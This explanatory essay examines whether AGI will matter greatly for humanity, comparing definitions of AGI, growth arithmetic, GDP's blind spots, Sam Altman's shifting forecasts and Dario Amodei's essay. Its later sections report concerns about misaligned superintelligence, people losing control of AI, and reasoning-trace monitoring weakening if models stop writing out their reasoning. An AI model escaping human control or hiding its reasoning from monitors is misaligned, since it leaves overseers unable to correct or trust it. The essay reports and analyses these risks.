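# Will AGI matter greatly for humanity? The competing predictions and the evidence behind them

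## What AGI means and how its effect could be measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive or economically valuable work. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that AGI could help "elevate humanity". In December 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think and "matter much less". Whether these statements conflict depends on what AGI means in each, which effects count as mattering, and over how many years they are measured.

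### Three definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition counts only work that somebody would pay for. "Most" means that people could still be better at a large share of that work, and "highly autonomous" excludes software that needs a person to guide each step. OpenAI's 2023 post "Planning for AGI and beyond" uses a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work, autonomy or a share of tasks. A system that answered almost any question better than a specialist, but could not run a project unattended for a week, would arguably meet the 2023 definition but not the charter's.

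Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, defines AGI much more strictly. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he describes a system with every cognitive ability that people have, including the rarest. It would have to produce a new theory of physics on the scale of general relativity, or a new genre of art as Picasso did. Proving a known conjecture would not be enough, because he thinks coming up with an important one is much harder. The system would also need the physical skill of an athlete. Kantrowitz suggested that this would be a superintelligence, the usual name for an AI far more capable than people in nearly every cognitive field. Hassabis disagreed, saying that individual people have done all of these things. He also rejected Altman's reported wish for everyone to agree that AGI had already "whooshed by", and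 complained that AGI was becoming a marketing term. Hassabis and Altman have both led companies that sell AI, so neither is a neutral judge of what counts as AGI.

Where the bar for AGI is set affects both when AGI arrives and how large its effect is when it does. Suppose that AI systems improve steadily, and that their effect on the world grows as they improve and more people use them. An observer with a low bar will see AI cross it early, when the systems still cannot do a good deal of what people do and few firms have had time to build them into their work, so the effect will probably be small then. An observer with Hassabis's bar will wait longer, until machines can found new sciences and the economy has had years to absorb earlier systems. These two observers could agree about what AI will do in every year to 2050 and still disagree about whether AGI mattered. OpenAI's 2023 text also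 treated progress as gradual, describing the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence".

People who define AGI strictly can still expect it soon. In January 2026 Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away. By October, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he expected it within two to three years while still requiring the full cognitive range of the human brain. His definition had not changed, so the shorter forecast must reflect his view of how fast the technology is moving.

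AGI can be discussed without setting a single threshold for it. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, uses "post-AGI" for a class of scenarios in which AI systems can do, coordinate or improve a large share of valuable cognitive work, and treats generality, performance and autonomy as properties that can vary separately. This approach is more useful for judging effects, because a highly capable system that needs constant supervision would change an economy differently from a mediocre one that needs none.

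### What "matter" can refer to

Most quantitative predictions concern output. Economists usually measure it by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Jobs are a separate question, because production can rise while wages fall. Ruan points out that once machines do much of the work, wages stop being a reliable way to share out what the economy produces. Ruan also notes that employment figures don't measure part of what people get from a job, such as status, skill and companionship.

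Health and science may matter more than either. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that AI able to accelerate science was "perhaps more impactful than everything else". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) discusses a 2026 article by the economist Charles Jones, who expects AI to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term. The post also takes from his article the possibility that AI-assisted research could give the average person several more decades of healthy life. Someone who expected both would predict a larger effect on welfare than on output.

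Who holds power has to be measured separately from economic growth. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that either a small handful of companies could control superintelligence or people could hold power in a decentralised way, and he preferred the latter. The economy could grow at the same rate under either arrangement. Human survival also needs its own measure, since a catastrophe could happen without an economic boom first. In the 2023 text, OpenAI committed to acting as if the risks were existential, meaning they threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future.

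A prediction about any of these needs a time horizon. A person who expects little to change in the week a laboratory announces AGI does not contradict someone who expects a transformed world in 2100. Jones, for example, says AI is likely to be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but expects its effect on growth to stay modest for a decade or two. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, also limit their doubts to the next 10 to 15 years and decline to argue about 2080.

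AGI's measured effect depends on the baseline as much as on the time horizon. Conversable Economist reports Jones's finding that US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, through electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. None of these inventions visibly raised the trend. Perhaps even great inventions have little effect on growth rates, or perhaps the economy needed every one of them to keep growing at 2 percent. If AI is likewise needed to sustain that rate, 2 percent growth in 2040 would show no effect relative to the historical trend but a large one relative to an economy without AI. Nobody can observe an economy without AI, so forecasters mostly use the historical trend as their baseline.

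### From capability to output

Capability is what a system can do in tests or demonstrations. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, professions and daily life, including the reorganisation of work that makes it useful. Capability can grow much faster than diffusion. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, as Jones notes, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider double-digit economic growth in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely. Studies that count the tasks AI could perform measure only capability. Ruan stresses that such "exposure" describes a technological possibility and does not predict adoption or job loss.

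Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that change management is the real obstacle to diffusion (*Satya Nadella*, 2025). He described how a multinational company made forecasts before it had personal computers, email and spreadsheets. Staff sent faxes around, somebody turned the faxes into a memo, and others added their numbers as the memo circulated. Buying computers would not by itself have changed that routine. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* calls the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it "capability overhang". As evidence, OpenAI reports that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing as a typical user. Because this figure measures use and not results, it shows that the gap exists but not what closing it would be worth.

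To see whether a technology has made an economy more productive, economists often turn to total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. In the standard accounting,

growth of output = growth of TFP + (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of labour).

If capital's share of income is one third and firms enlarge the capital stock by 3 percent by building data centres, output rises by 1 percent with no change in TFP. TFP rises only when the same workers and machines produce more than before. A prediction about TFP is therefore narrower than a prediction about GDP, and the two can be compared only after converting one into the other.

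### Growth arithmetic

Annual growth rates are hard to judge intuitively because small rates compound into very large increases. Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working back to the annual rate. If income multiplies by *M* over *T* years, the annual growth rate is *M* to the power 1/*T*, minus one. Doubling income in 15 years therefore requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise requires 16.6 percent.

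| Annual growth | Years to double | Multiple after 15 years | Multiple after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 | 2,600 |

The bottom row is a common definition of "explosive growth". According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy and a later paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu both set the threshold at 30 percent a year for the whole world. Other writers use figures as low as 15 percent. Much smaller differences in growth add up within a lifetime. AEI's *How much AI driven productivity growth do we want* compares productivity growth of around 3 percent at the peak of the 1990s digital boom with the roughly 1.5 percent that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Living standards would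 double in 24 years at the higher rate and in 47 years at the lower one.

The rates in the table apply only if growth jumps to its new rate at once. If growth starts slowly, it has to be faster later to reach the same total. For example, if income grew by 2 percent a year for five years and still doubled by year 15, it would have to grow by 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten years. For a tenfold rise by year 15 after the same slow start, it would have to grow by almost 25 percent a year.

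It is also easy to confuse a higher level of output with a higher growth rate. If AI makes an economy 10 percent larger over ten years than it would have been and then has no further effect, it adds about one percentage point to annual growth during that decade. Growth then returns to its earlier rate, and the economy stays 10 percent larger. If AI instead raises annual growth from 2 to 3 percent permanently, the first decade looks almost the same, so ten years of data would hardly distinguish the two cases. After 50 years, however, the economy is about 63 percent larger than it would have been.

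### Nadella's growth test

In the same interview, Patel asked what Microsoft would do with its AI if revenue from it grew tenfold, and Nadella replied that the first thing to look for was GDP growth. He argued that if AI is to rival the Industrial Revolution, it should bring similar growth. He dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Benchmarks are the standard tests developers use to compare their models. "The real benchmark," he said, "is: the world growing at 10%." Patel put the world economy at about $100 trillion, so 10 percent growth would add about $10 trillion of output in a year.

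The proposal is attractive because statistical offices, which do not sell AI, compile the figure, and because AI can raise it only if people use the technology. OpenAI has written that it expects a similar outcome, with AI enabling double-digit GDP growth.

However, this test is underspecified. Nadella mentioned 10 percent, then 7 percent, then 5 percent after inflation for the developed world, and he gave no date. The table shows that 15 years of growth at 5 percent makes people about twice as rich, while 10 percent makes them more than four times as rich. He also described developed economies as growing by 2 percent, or zero after inflation. That is too low, because the long-run US trend of 2 percent is already adjusted for inflation. Growth also measures AI's effect rather than its capability. A machine could meet even Hassabis's definition while the world economy grew at its usual pace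 for years, if firms were slow to reorganise around it. Growth below 10 percent would then show that AGI had not yet transformed the economy, but it would not rule out that AGI existed.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP adds up market transactions, so it largely misses useful services that have no price. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) lists free software, leisure, better health and work at home among the omissions. For example, cooking a meal adds to GDP in a restaurant but not at home. As a partial remedy, researchers on a project called GDP-B ask people how much money they would accept to give up a free product. Charles Jones and Peter Klenow have proposed another, a welfare index that counts factors such as leisure and length of life alongside consumption.

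Trammell's more serious objection still applies after those repairs. Statisticians calculate real growth by averaging the growth of each good, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose an economy produces only food, in quantities that rise by 5 percent a year. Somebody then invents the string quartet, and performances increase by 1 percent a year. As food becomes abundant, an extra helping is worth less and less, so spending shifts towards music and measured growth falls from 5 percent towards 1. Yet people have all the food they would have had anyway, and music as well. Trammell concludes that across possible technological futures, faster GDP growth is only weakly connected with greater prosperity, even though richer countries are nearly always better places to live at any given time. The example proves that faster growth and greater prosperity don't always go together, but how often they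 would diverge is a matter of judgement, since Trammell declines to assign probabilities to the different futures.

The AI industry is hard to find in the national accounts. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, explain that most AI output is an intermediate good, which one business buys to make something else. If a law firm spends $1 million on AI and bills households $10 million, GDP includes only the $10 million. They estimate that US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or by more than 140 percent a year. After adjusting for the falling price of AI at a fixed level of test performance, they estimate that AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. The gap between these two growth rates comes largely from the price adjustment, and Korinek and McKelvey concede that better test scores may not translate into economic value.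 GDP still captures some of AI's benefits. If AI lets the law firm serve more clients with the same staff, for example, GDP includes the extra services.

If a predicted boom doesn't appear in GDP, the forecaster can blame these omissions, which is a reason to name the measure in advance. Someone who expects AI to lengthen lives can predict death rates. GDP is a bad substitute because it includes what patients and insurers pay for treatment but not the years of life that patients gain. A cheap pill that replaced an expensive operation could even reduce health spending.

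Catastrophic risk is even further from what the national accounts measure. Two countries could report the same GDP this year even if one faced a 10 percent chance of ruin next year, and spending to guard against that risk would count as output like any other spending. Economists can add the risk to their analysis separately. Ruan cites a 2024 analysis by Jones that weighs AI-driven growth against existential risk. But such a calculation needs a probability of disaster, which no statistical office publishes.

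## OpenAI's two predictions: AGI will elevate humanity, and AGI will matter less than expected

OpenAI published "Planning for AGI and beyond" in February 2023. Less than a year later, Altman began telling audiences that AGI would change the world less than people thought. OpenAI has not withdrawn its earlier prediction that AGI will elevate humanity, and Altman has since repeated versions of both predictions, sometimes in the same essay.

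### What OpenAI promised in 2023

OpenAI said AGI could bring greater abundance, a "turbocharged" world economy, and scientific discoveries that change what is possible. These benefits would come mainly from giving everybody help with almost any mental task, which would take human ingenuity and creativity much further. OpenAI also expected wide access to AI to produce more research, decentralise power and bring in more people with new ideas.

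OpenAI offered little beyond that general mechanism to support its predictions of abundance and economic growth. It didn't explain how cheap help with thinking would lead to more housing or energy, or say how fast the economy would grow. It said more about science, arguing that an AGI good enough at AI research could help build a better successor, which could then speed up research further. OpenAI thought this feedback loop might cause major changes "surprisingly quickly", and that the final stages would probably be fast even if the start was slow.

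OpenAI also expected AGI to bring serious risks of misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption, and it listed job displacement among the questions society would face. It warned that a misaligned superintelligence, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, could do "grievous harm" to the world, as could an autocratic government with a decisive lead in superintelligence. In response, OpenAI proposed releasing successively stronger systems so that people and governments could adapt, and coordinating with other developers to slow down at critical moments. It also conceded that progress could "hit a wall" and that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far.

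The essay gave no date, growth rate or measure of welfare for checking the promise. It also linked the most extreme changes to what would come after the first AGI. OpenAI thought that progress would probably continue, and that if it kept up the previous decade's pace for a long time, the world "could become extremely different". On this reading, the arrival of AGI did not itself have to transform anything.

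### Davos and DealBook

Altman's tone had changed by January 2024, when he spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. VentureBeat reported that he said at a Bloomberg event that AGI could come in the "reasonably close-ish future" but would change both the world and jobs "much less than we all think". In a separate conversation with Nadella and Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, he predicted that the world would "freak out for two weeks" over AGI and then go back to normal life. He also doubted that anybody still agreed on what the term meant.

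Altman repeated the prediction on 4 December 2024, when Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed him at *The New York Times*'s DealBook Summit. Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* quotes him at length. Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less". He said that many of the safety concerns OpenAI and others had raised "don't come at the AGI moment". AGI could be built, he said, and the world would go on "mostly the same way", although the economy would grow faster. He added that a "long continuation" would then lead from AGI to superintelligence.

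These remarks are easy to overstate. Altman predicted that AGI would matter "much less" than most people expect, but he didn't say how much they expect it to matter. Someone who expects mass unemployment within a year could be badly wrong even if AGI doubled the rate of economic growth. Altman also said that many safety concerns come later, but he didn't say that all of them do. McKay, in *OpenAI's Altman*, took him to be describing AGI's initial effect on daily life, which fits Altman's reference to a long continuation afterwards.

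In another part of the interview, quoted by Windows Central, Altman said that OpenAI intended to treat AGI as a marker along the way and had left itself "some flexibility". This helps explain why he expected so little from the arrival of AGI. If OpenAI passes AGI while building something much more powerful, most of the effect will come later.

### Why Altman expected a quiet arrival

Altman's first reason was that AI improves steadily. At Davos he called AGI a "surprisingly continuous thing", with a much better model every year. If each model improves on the last by a similar amount, the year AI crosses the threshold for AGI will look much like the year before.

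In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly computing power and data. By this rule, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. If developers multiply their spending by the same factor each year, intelligence rises by the same amount each year, with no jump at AGI.

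In the same essay, Altman claimed that the economic value of intelligence grows super-exponentially as intelligence rises in equal steps. In ordinary exponential growth, each step multiplies value by the same factor, such as 10, but in super-exponential growth the factor itself rises, for example from 10 to 20 to 40. Those three steps would multiply value by 8,000, and the last step would account for more than 97 percent of the final total. Steady technical progress could therefore have a modest effect around the time AGI arrives and an enormous effect later.

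Altman gave no data for this claim about value, although the case for huge later effects depends heavily on it. He did support a separate claim, that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. He wrote that the price of a token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes) fell about 150-fold from OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023 to its successor, GPT-4o, in mid-2024. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) put the fall at about fortyfold a year. Falling prices make wide use more likely, but they don't show that each step in intelligence is worth more than the last.

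Steady improvement in capability also doesn't guarantee steady effects. Suppose an AI system can do 19 of the 20 tasks in a job, and the employer still needs a person for the twentieth. When the next model can do that task too, the employer may no longer need the person, even though the model improved only slightly. In 2023, OpenAI itself expected a fast final stage, which is another way gradual progress could lead to sudden change.

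Altman's second reason was inertia, which OpenAI illustrated in November 2025 with the Turing test. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if it can be mistaken for a person in conversation. OpenAI observed that AI had passed the popular version of the test and that daily life had changed little apart from some good new products. It expected life to remain "surprisingly constant" over the next few years despite rapid progress, because habits persist even when people have much better tools.

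However, the Turing test is limited evidence about how much AGI will matter. A machine that converses convincingly may be unable to run a payroll or design a bridge, so employers had no reason to reorganise their firms when AI passed the test. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most paid work, and such systems would give employers a much stronger reason. The comparison holds only if habits and institutions would slow the adoption even of machines that could do the work.

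The third reason was the distance between AGI and superintelligence, since Altman thought the large effects would come with superintelligence. Windows Central reported in December 2024 that he expected it to bring a tenfold surge in technological breakthroughs. OpenAI likewise used the word "catastrophic" about superintelligent systems in its November 2025 post. But Altman did not say at DealBook how long the "long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence would take. If it took 20 years, life would stay fairly normal for a long time after AGI arrived, but if it took two, people would hardly notice that period.

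### Do the two predictions conflict?

The two predictions do not conflict over a few decades. Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that the long-term changes to society and the economy "will be huge", which agrees with the 2023 essay. The predictions also conflict little over the first year or two after AGI, because in 2023 OpenAI hoped for a gradual transition and did not forecast how people would live immediately afterwards. OpenAI still uses the older language as well. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's work as developing AI that "elevates humanity".

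The definition of AGI makes more difference. DealBook Summit's page for the interview, *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society*, describes AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. It would be surprising if such a machine left jobs mostly unchanged for long. But in *Three Observations* Altman defined AGI more loosely, as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. Matching people is easier than outperforming them, as OpenAI's charter requires, and "many fields" could cover much less than the charter's "most economically valuable work."

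The AI worker he described in the same essay was also modest in ability. It was a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision, lack the biggest new ideas and be surprisingly bad at some things. If a system like this counts as AGI, or nearly does, it would not be surprising if its arrival had a small effect. But Altman also asked readers to imagine a million such agents in every field of knowledge work, so he did not think modest ability had to mean a small effect.

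The two positions differ on safety. In 2023 OpenAI said that it was becoming more cautious as its systems got closer to AGI, and it chose to treat the risks of AGI and its successors as existential. By December 2024 Altman was saying that many of the concerns would arise after AGI. This was consistent with part of the 2023 essay, which linked some of the worst outcomes, such as an autocratic regime with a decisive lead, to superintelligence. But the essay also described misuse, accidents and disruption as risks of AGI itself. A developer who accepted the 2024 account would have less reason to slow down before AGI than one who accepted the 2023 account.

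Altman's statements about jobs are also in some tension. At Davos, he said that AGI would change jobs much less than people thought. In February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, he said that AI would make "big categories of jobs" obsolete while barely affecting others. His example was graphic design, where AI images cost almost nothing but the price of human-made art had continued to rise. Both statements could be true if most people expect an even larger upheaval. Without numbers for what he and most people expected, it is impossible to tell whether he changed his mind.

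### The Microsoft clause and the commercial explanation

Altman may also have had commercial reasons to lower expectations. According to Beebom, "many analysts" believed OpenAI was shifting its focus from AGI to superintelligence. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, made a commercial motive plausible because it gave the word AGI legal consequences.

Under the terms VentureBeat described in January 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, using the definition in the charter. Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's intellectual property, along with other commercial terms, covered only technology from before AGI. The board could therefore have denied Microsoft access to OpenAI's most advanced systems by declaring AGI.

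This arrangement gave OpenAI two possible reasons to play AGI down. If the company wanted to escape its obligations, a low bar would make it easier for its board to declare AGI achieved, and people who expected little from AGI might accept the declaration more readily. Presenting AGI as a vague milestone that need not interrupt business would also help OpenAI if it wanted to keep Microsoft's support. The first motive would lead OpenAI to declare AGI early and the second would lead it to avoid declaring AGI at all, but Altman's remarks fit both, so they don't show which motive he had, or whether he had either.

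Minton Beddoes raised the clause with Altman and Nadella at Davos. Altman replied that OpenAI's board would sit down and reconsider at some point, and that he hoped the company would continue to sell its technology. Nadella seemed unconcerned. By then, most of the directors responsible for judging whether OpenAI had reached AGI had left, after the board fired Altman in November 2023 and the company rehired him days later. VentureBeat pointed to this change in the board, and to the business audience at Davos, as context for Altman's milder tone.

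Altman addressed the contract in a footnote to *Three Observations*, writing that he used the term AGI to communicate clearly and did not intend to alter the definitions that governed OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. He expected the partnership to be long-term. The footnote shows that he knew how his use of the word might be interpreted, but a public assurance to an investor can't establish his motives.

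The companies later weakened the clause. An agreement announced in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 and include models built after AGI. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would still end once the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement so that these payments would continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress.

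These changes allow a rough test of the commercial explanation. If Altman played AGI down mainly because of the clause, he should have had less reason to do so once the clause lost most of its force. Yet OpenAI predicted little change in daily life in November 2025, after the first revision, and Altman emphasised economic inertia again in August 2026, after the second. This counts against the clause as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule out other commercial motives, such as reassuring customers who fear disruption or discouraging strict regulation. OpenAI also has a reason to exaggerate AGI's effect, since investors who expect a transformed economy will pay more for a share of the company. The claim that any of these incentives shaped Altman's predictions remains speculation.

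### Both predictions in the same essays

*Three Observations* perhaps combines the two predictions most clearly. Altman wrote that people in 2025 would mostly spend their time as they had in 2024, and would still fall in love, start families and argue online. But he also wrote that by 2035 anyone should be able to command intellectual capacity equivalent to everyone alive in 2025. He compared AI with the transistor, which spread through almost every part of the economy until people stopped thinking about it. By this comparison, AI could have an enormous effect that few people notice day to day.

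He expected the benefits to be uneven. Some industries would change very little, while science would probably advance much faster, an effect he thought might surpass all others. The price of many goods would fall dramatically, but luxury goods and scarce resources such as land might become much more expensive. He also worried that AI could upset the balance of power between capital and labour. As one remedy, he considered giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", an allowance of computing power for using AI.

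Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity", published in June 2025, had a similar structure. He argued that the takeoff towards superintelligence had already begun, but that it would feel manageable to the people living through it. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and enjoy ordinary pleasures, although intelligence and energy would be far more abundant than ever before. "Gentle" describes how the change would feel, as he expected it to become immense.

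In a November 2025 post, OpenAI said it expected AI to make very small scientific discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" that systems would make more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The post also described two views of how AI might spread. In the first, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, and society has time to adapt using conventional policy. In the second, superintelligence develops and spreads faster than humanity has ever experienced, and ordinary regulation can't do much. OpenAI thought that AI at around the existing level of capability fitted the first view and should face little additional regulation. For the second, it called for governments to coordinate closely on dangers such as bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

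The Decoder reported that Altman said in February 2026 that AGI was "pretty close" and superintelligence "not that far off", partly because OpenAI was using its own models to speed up its research. He expected "a faster takeoff" than he had originally thought and found this stressful. This weakens the argument he made at DealBook, because a shorter gap between AGI and superintelligence leaves less time in which the world could go on mostly as before.

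In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, returned to a slower historical model, comparing AI with the arrival of electricity in rural America in the 1920s. Electricity's benefits spread slowly and unevenly, but lighting, pumps, refrigerators and radios eventually changed ordinary life. They credited electrification and related advances with much of a 23-year rise in average lifespan and a rise of "about 50% or so" in average income by the end of the century. The income figure looks far too low for the United States, where the long-run growth trend of 2 percent a year multiplies income more than four times in 75 years.

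Another weakness of the electricity comparison is that AI could help design its successors, which power stations couldn't do. Altman and Pachocki themselves expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and OpenAI aims to have AI systems doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. If this feedback loop is strong, AI could improve much faster than electrical technology did. Households and firms might still take decades to reorganise, but they would be adapting to a technology that kept changing.

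### The admission about inertia

On 23 August 2026 Altman discussed his record as a forecaster with the podcaster David Senra. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, he had expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry quickly when it appeared in 2023. He now thought he had been wrong about the speed, because people carried on with their existing work, bought from the same companies and wanted familiar tools. He was somewhat relieved, because this inertia would make an enormous transition slower and smoother.

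Altman used himself as an example. He had access to Codex, OpenAI's tool for handing computer work over to AI, but he still clicked through emails, copied text between chat applications and kept to-do lists as he had for 20 years. He said he didn't enjoy working this way and couldn't fully explain why he continued. If the head of OpenAI is slow to adopt its products, a company with thousands of employees will probably be slower.

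This admission is more informative than his remarks at Davos because it concerns a prediction that failed. It also goes against one of his commercial interests, since OpenAI earns more when customers adopt its products quickly. But the evidence comes from AI systems from 2023 to 2026, which needed a lot of human direction, so it can't show how quickly people would adopt a system that could do a whole job unaided.

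Altman also blamed much of the inertia on OpenAI's products, which is a reason it might not last. He compared AI with smartphones before the iPhone. When he owned a Palm Treo in about 2003 or 2004, much of the necessary technology already existed, but nobody had yet found the design that would change how people used their phones. He thought a similar breakthrough in the design of AI products was still to come. He also wanted AI agents to have far more information about a user's work, including tens of thousands of pages of background material that no human adviser could read. Better products could speed up adoption considerably if poor design and missing information are the main obstacles, but if the obstacle is habit, people will change more slowly whatever OpenAI builds.

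In February, Altman said the technology was advancing faster than he had expected, and in August he said the economy was absorbing it more slowly than he had expected. If he was right both times, the gap between what AI can do and how much it is used is growing. That would support his prediction about the moment AGI arrives, but it would not imply that AGI matters less overall.

### Limits on superintelligence and a "new renaissance"

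Altman's public statements in autumn 2026 were mostly about control. The Free Press Journal reported a 14 September post in which he described two ways AI could go very badly: people could lose control of the future to AI, or power could concentrate in a single person or company. Katz (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, reported that Altman appeared with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and called for "more caution, not less" in the race between AI companies. His reported remarks were about safety, not whether AGI would matter less than people thought.

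Altman's other remarks that month suggest that he expected a large effect. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that he and Brockman strongly opposed a gradual handover of control to AI. Altman said it would be very bad if companies and the rest of the world treated the next four years as they had treated the last four. He wanted people to keep the ability to make decisions, invent things and shape their own future.

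On 30 November, four years after ChatGPT's launch, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

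Altman explained the reasoning in a post on X, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reproduced. He wrote that AI systems "vastly beyond our understanding" might also be beyond human control, and that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it wanted AI to become. OpenAI applied this even to a perfectly aligned system. On this view, people could lose control of a superintelligence that worked properly and pursued the right goals, because they could no longer understand what it was doing.

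OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI called perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. But perplexity measures a model's capability, not its effect on the world. A company could keep every model within a fixed limit and still increase their economic effect by running a million copies, as Altman asked readers to imagine in *Three Observations*.

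The proposal is consistent with Altman's view that the greatest dangers come with superintelligence, but less consistent with his claim that many safety concerns would not arise when AGI arrives. OpenAI wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people could still monitor models, and said this had already become harder. Brockman explained that researchers currently read the reasoning models write out as they solve problems, which would become less useful if advanced models did more of their computation without writing it down. In September OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work, at what it called "a real competitive cost". OpenAI faced serious safety problems while people still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived.

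Altman was more optimistic the next day at AWS re:Invent, Amazon's cloud computing conference. According to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, he said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knew of in the universe. He expected them to help people discover new science and build things that had once required years of work by a whole team. He said start-ups were already doing in a weekend what would previously have felt like years of work, and he predicted that people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027.

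The "new renaissance" closely resembles OpenAI's 2023 promise that AI would multiply what individuals can create and discover. Altman made the prediction at a sales event where OpenAI and Amazon were announcing an expanded partnership, and he again gave no figure for growth, income or health. The date he gave, the end of 2027, was for a change in what people expect from AI. Those expectations could change completely by then while most people still worked much as they had before, as Altman did with his email.

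## Dario Amodei's prediction of a century of progress in a decade

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude and competes with OpenAI. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Two months later, Altman told the DealBook audience that AGI would matter less than people thought. Amodei thought most people underestimated both how good and how bad AI's effects could be. The essay describes the good effects if "everything goes right", and he called its forecasts guesses.

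### The AI he assumes

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI", which he sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to do anything a person can do through a computer. It could work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary. It would have no body but could control robots and laboratory equipment. Its developers could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either on separate tasks or as a team.

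This is far more demanding than the software agent Altman described in *Three Observations*, which needed a lot of supervision and lacked the biggest new ideas. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Altman expected little to change when AI crosses a fairly low bar, and Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only once AI has crossed a much higher one. Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or could take much longer.

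### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei rejected two extreme views of what such a system could do. The first is that superior intelligence would solve every scientific problem within days, which he thought was impossible because somebody still has to build hardware and run experiments. The second is that better-than-human intelligence would add very little because missing data or social resistance would hold progress back. He found this equally implausible, because he could think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster.

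Amodei borrowed an idea from economics to decide between these extremes for a given task. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when the other inputs stay the same. For example, an air force with too few planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He proposed applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with the task and how soon.

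Suppose a medical project takes ten years, with six spent on thinking and four on waiting for cells to grow or patients to respond. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the project would still take four years, which is only 2.5 times as fast. It could be ten times as fast only if the waiting took a year or less. But AI could run many projects at once, so the number of results per year could rise much more than the speed of any one project. Amodei's forecast relies on this difference. He was open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

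He listed five limits on what intelligence can achieve, and expected most of them to weaken over time.

| Limit | Amodei's example | How it might bend |
|---|---|---|
| Slow experiments | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed | Laboratory methods that replace animal experiments |
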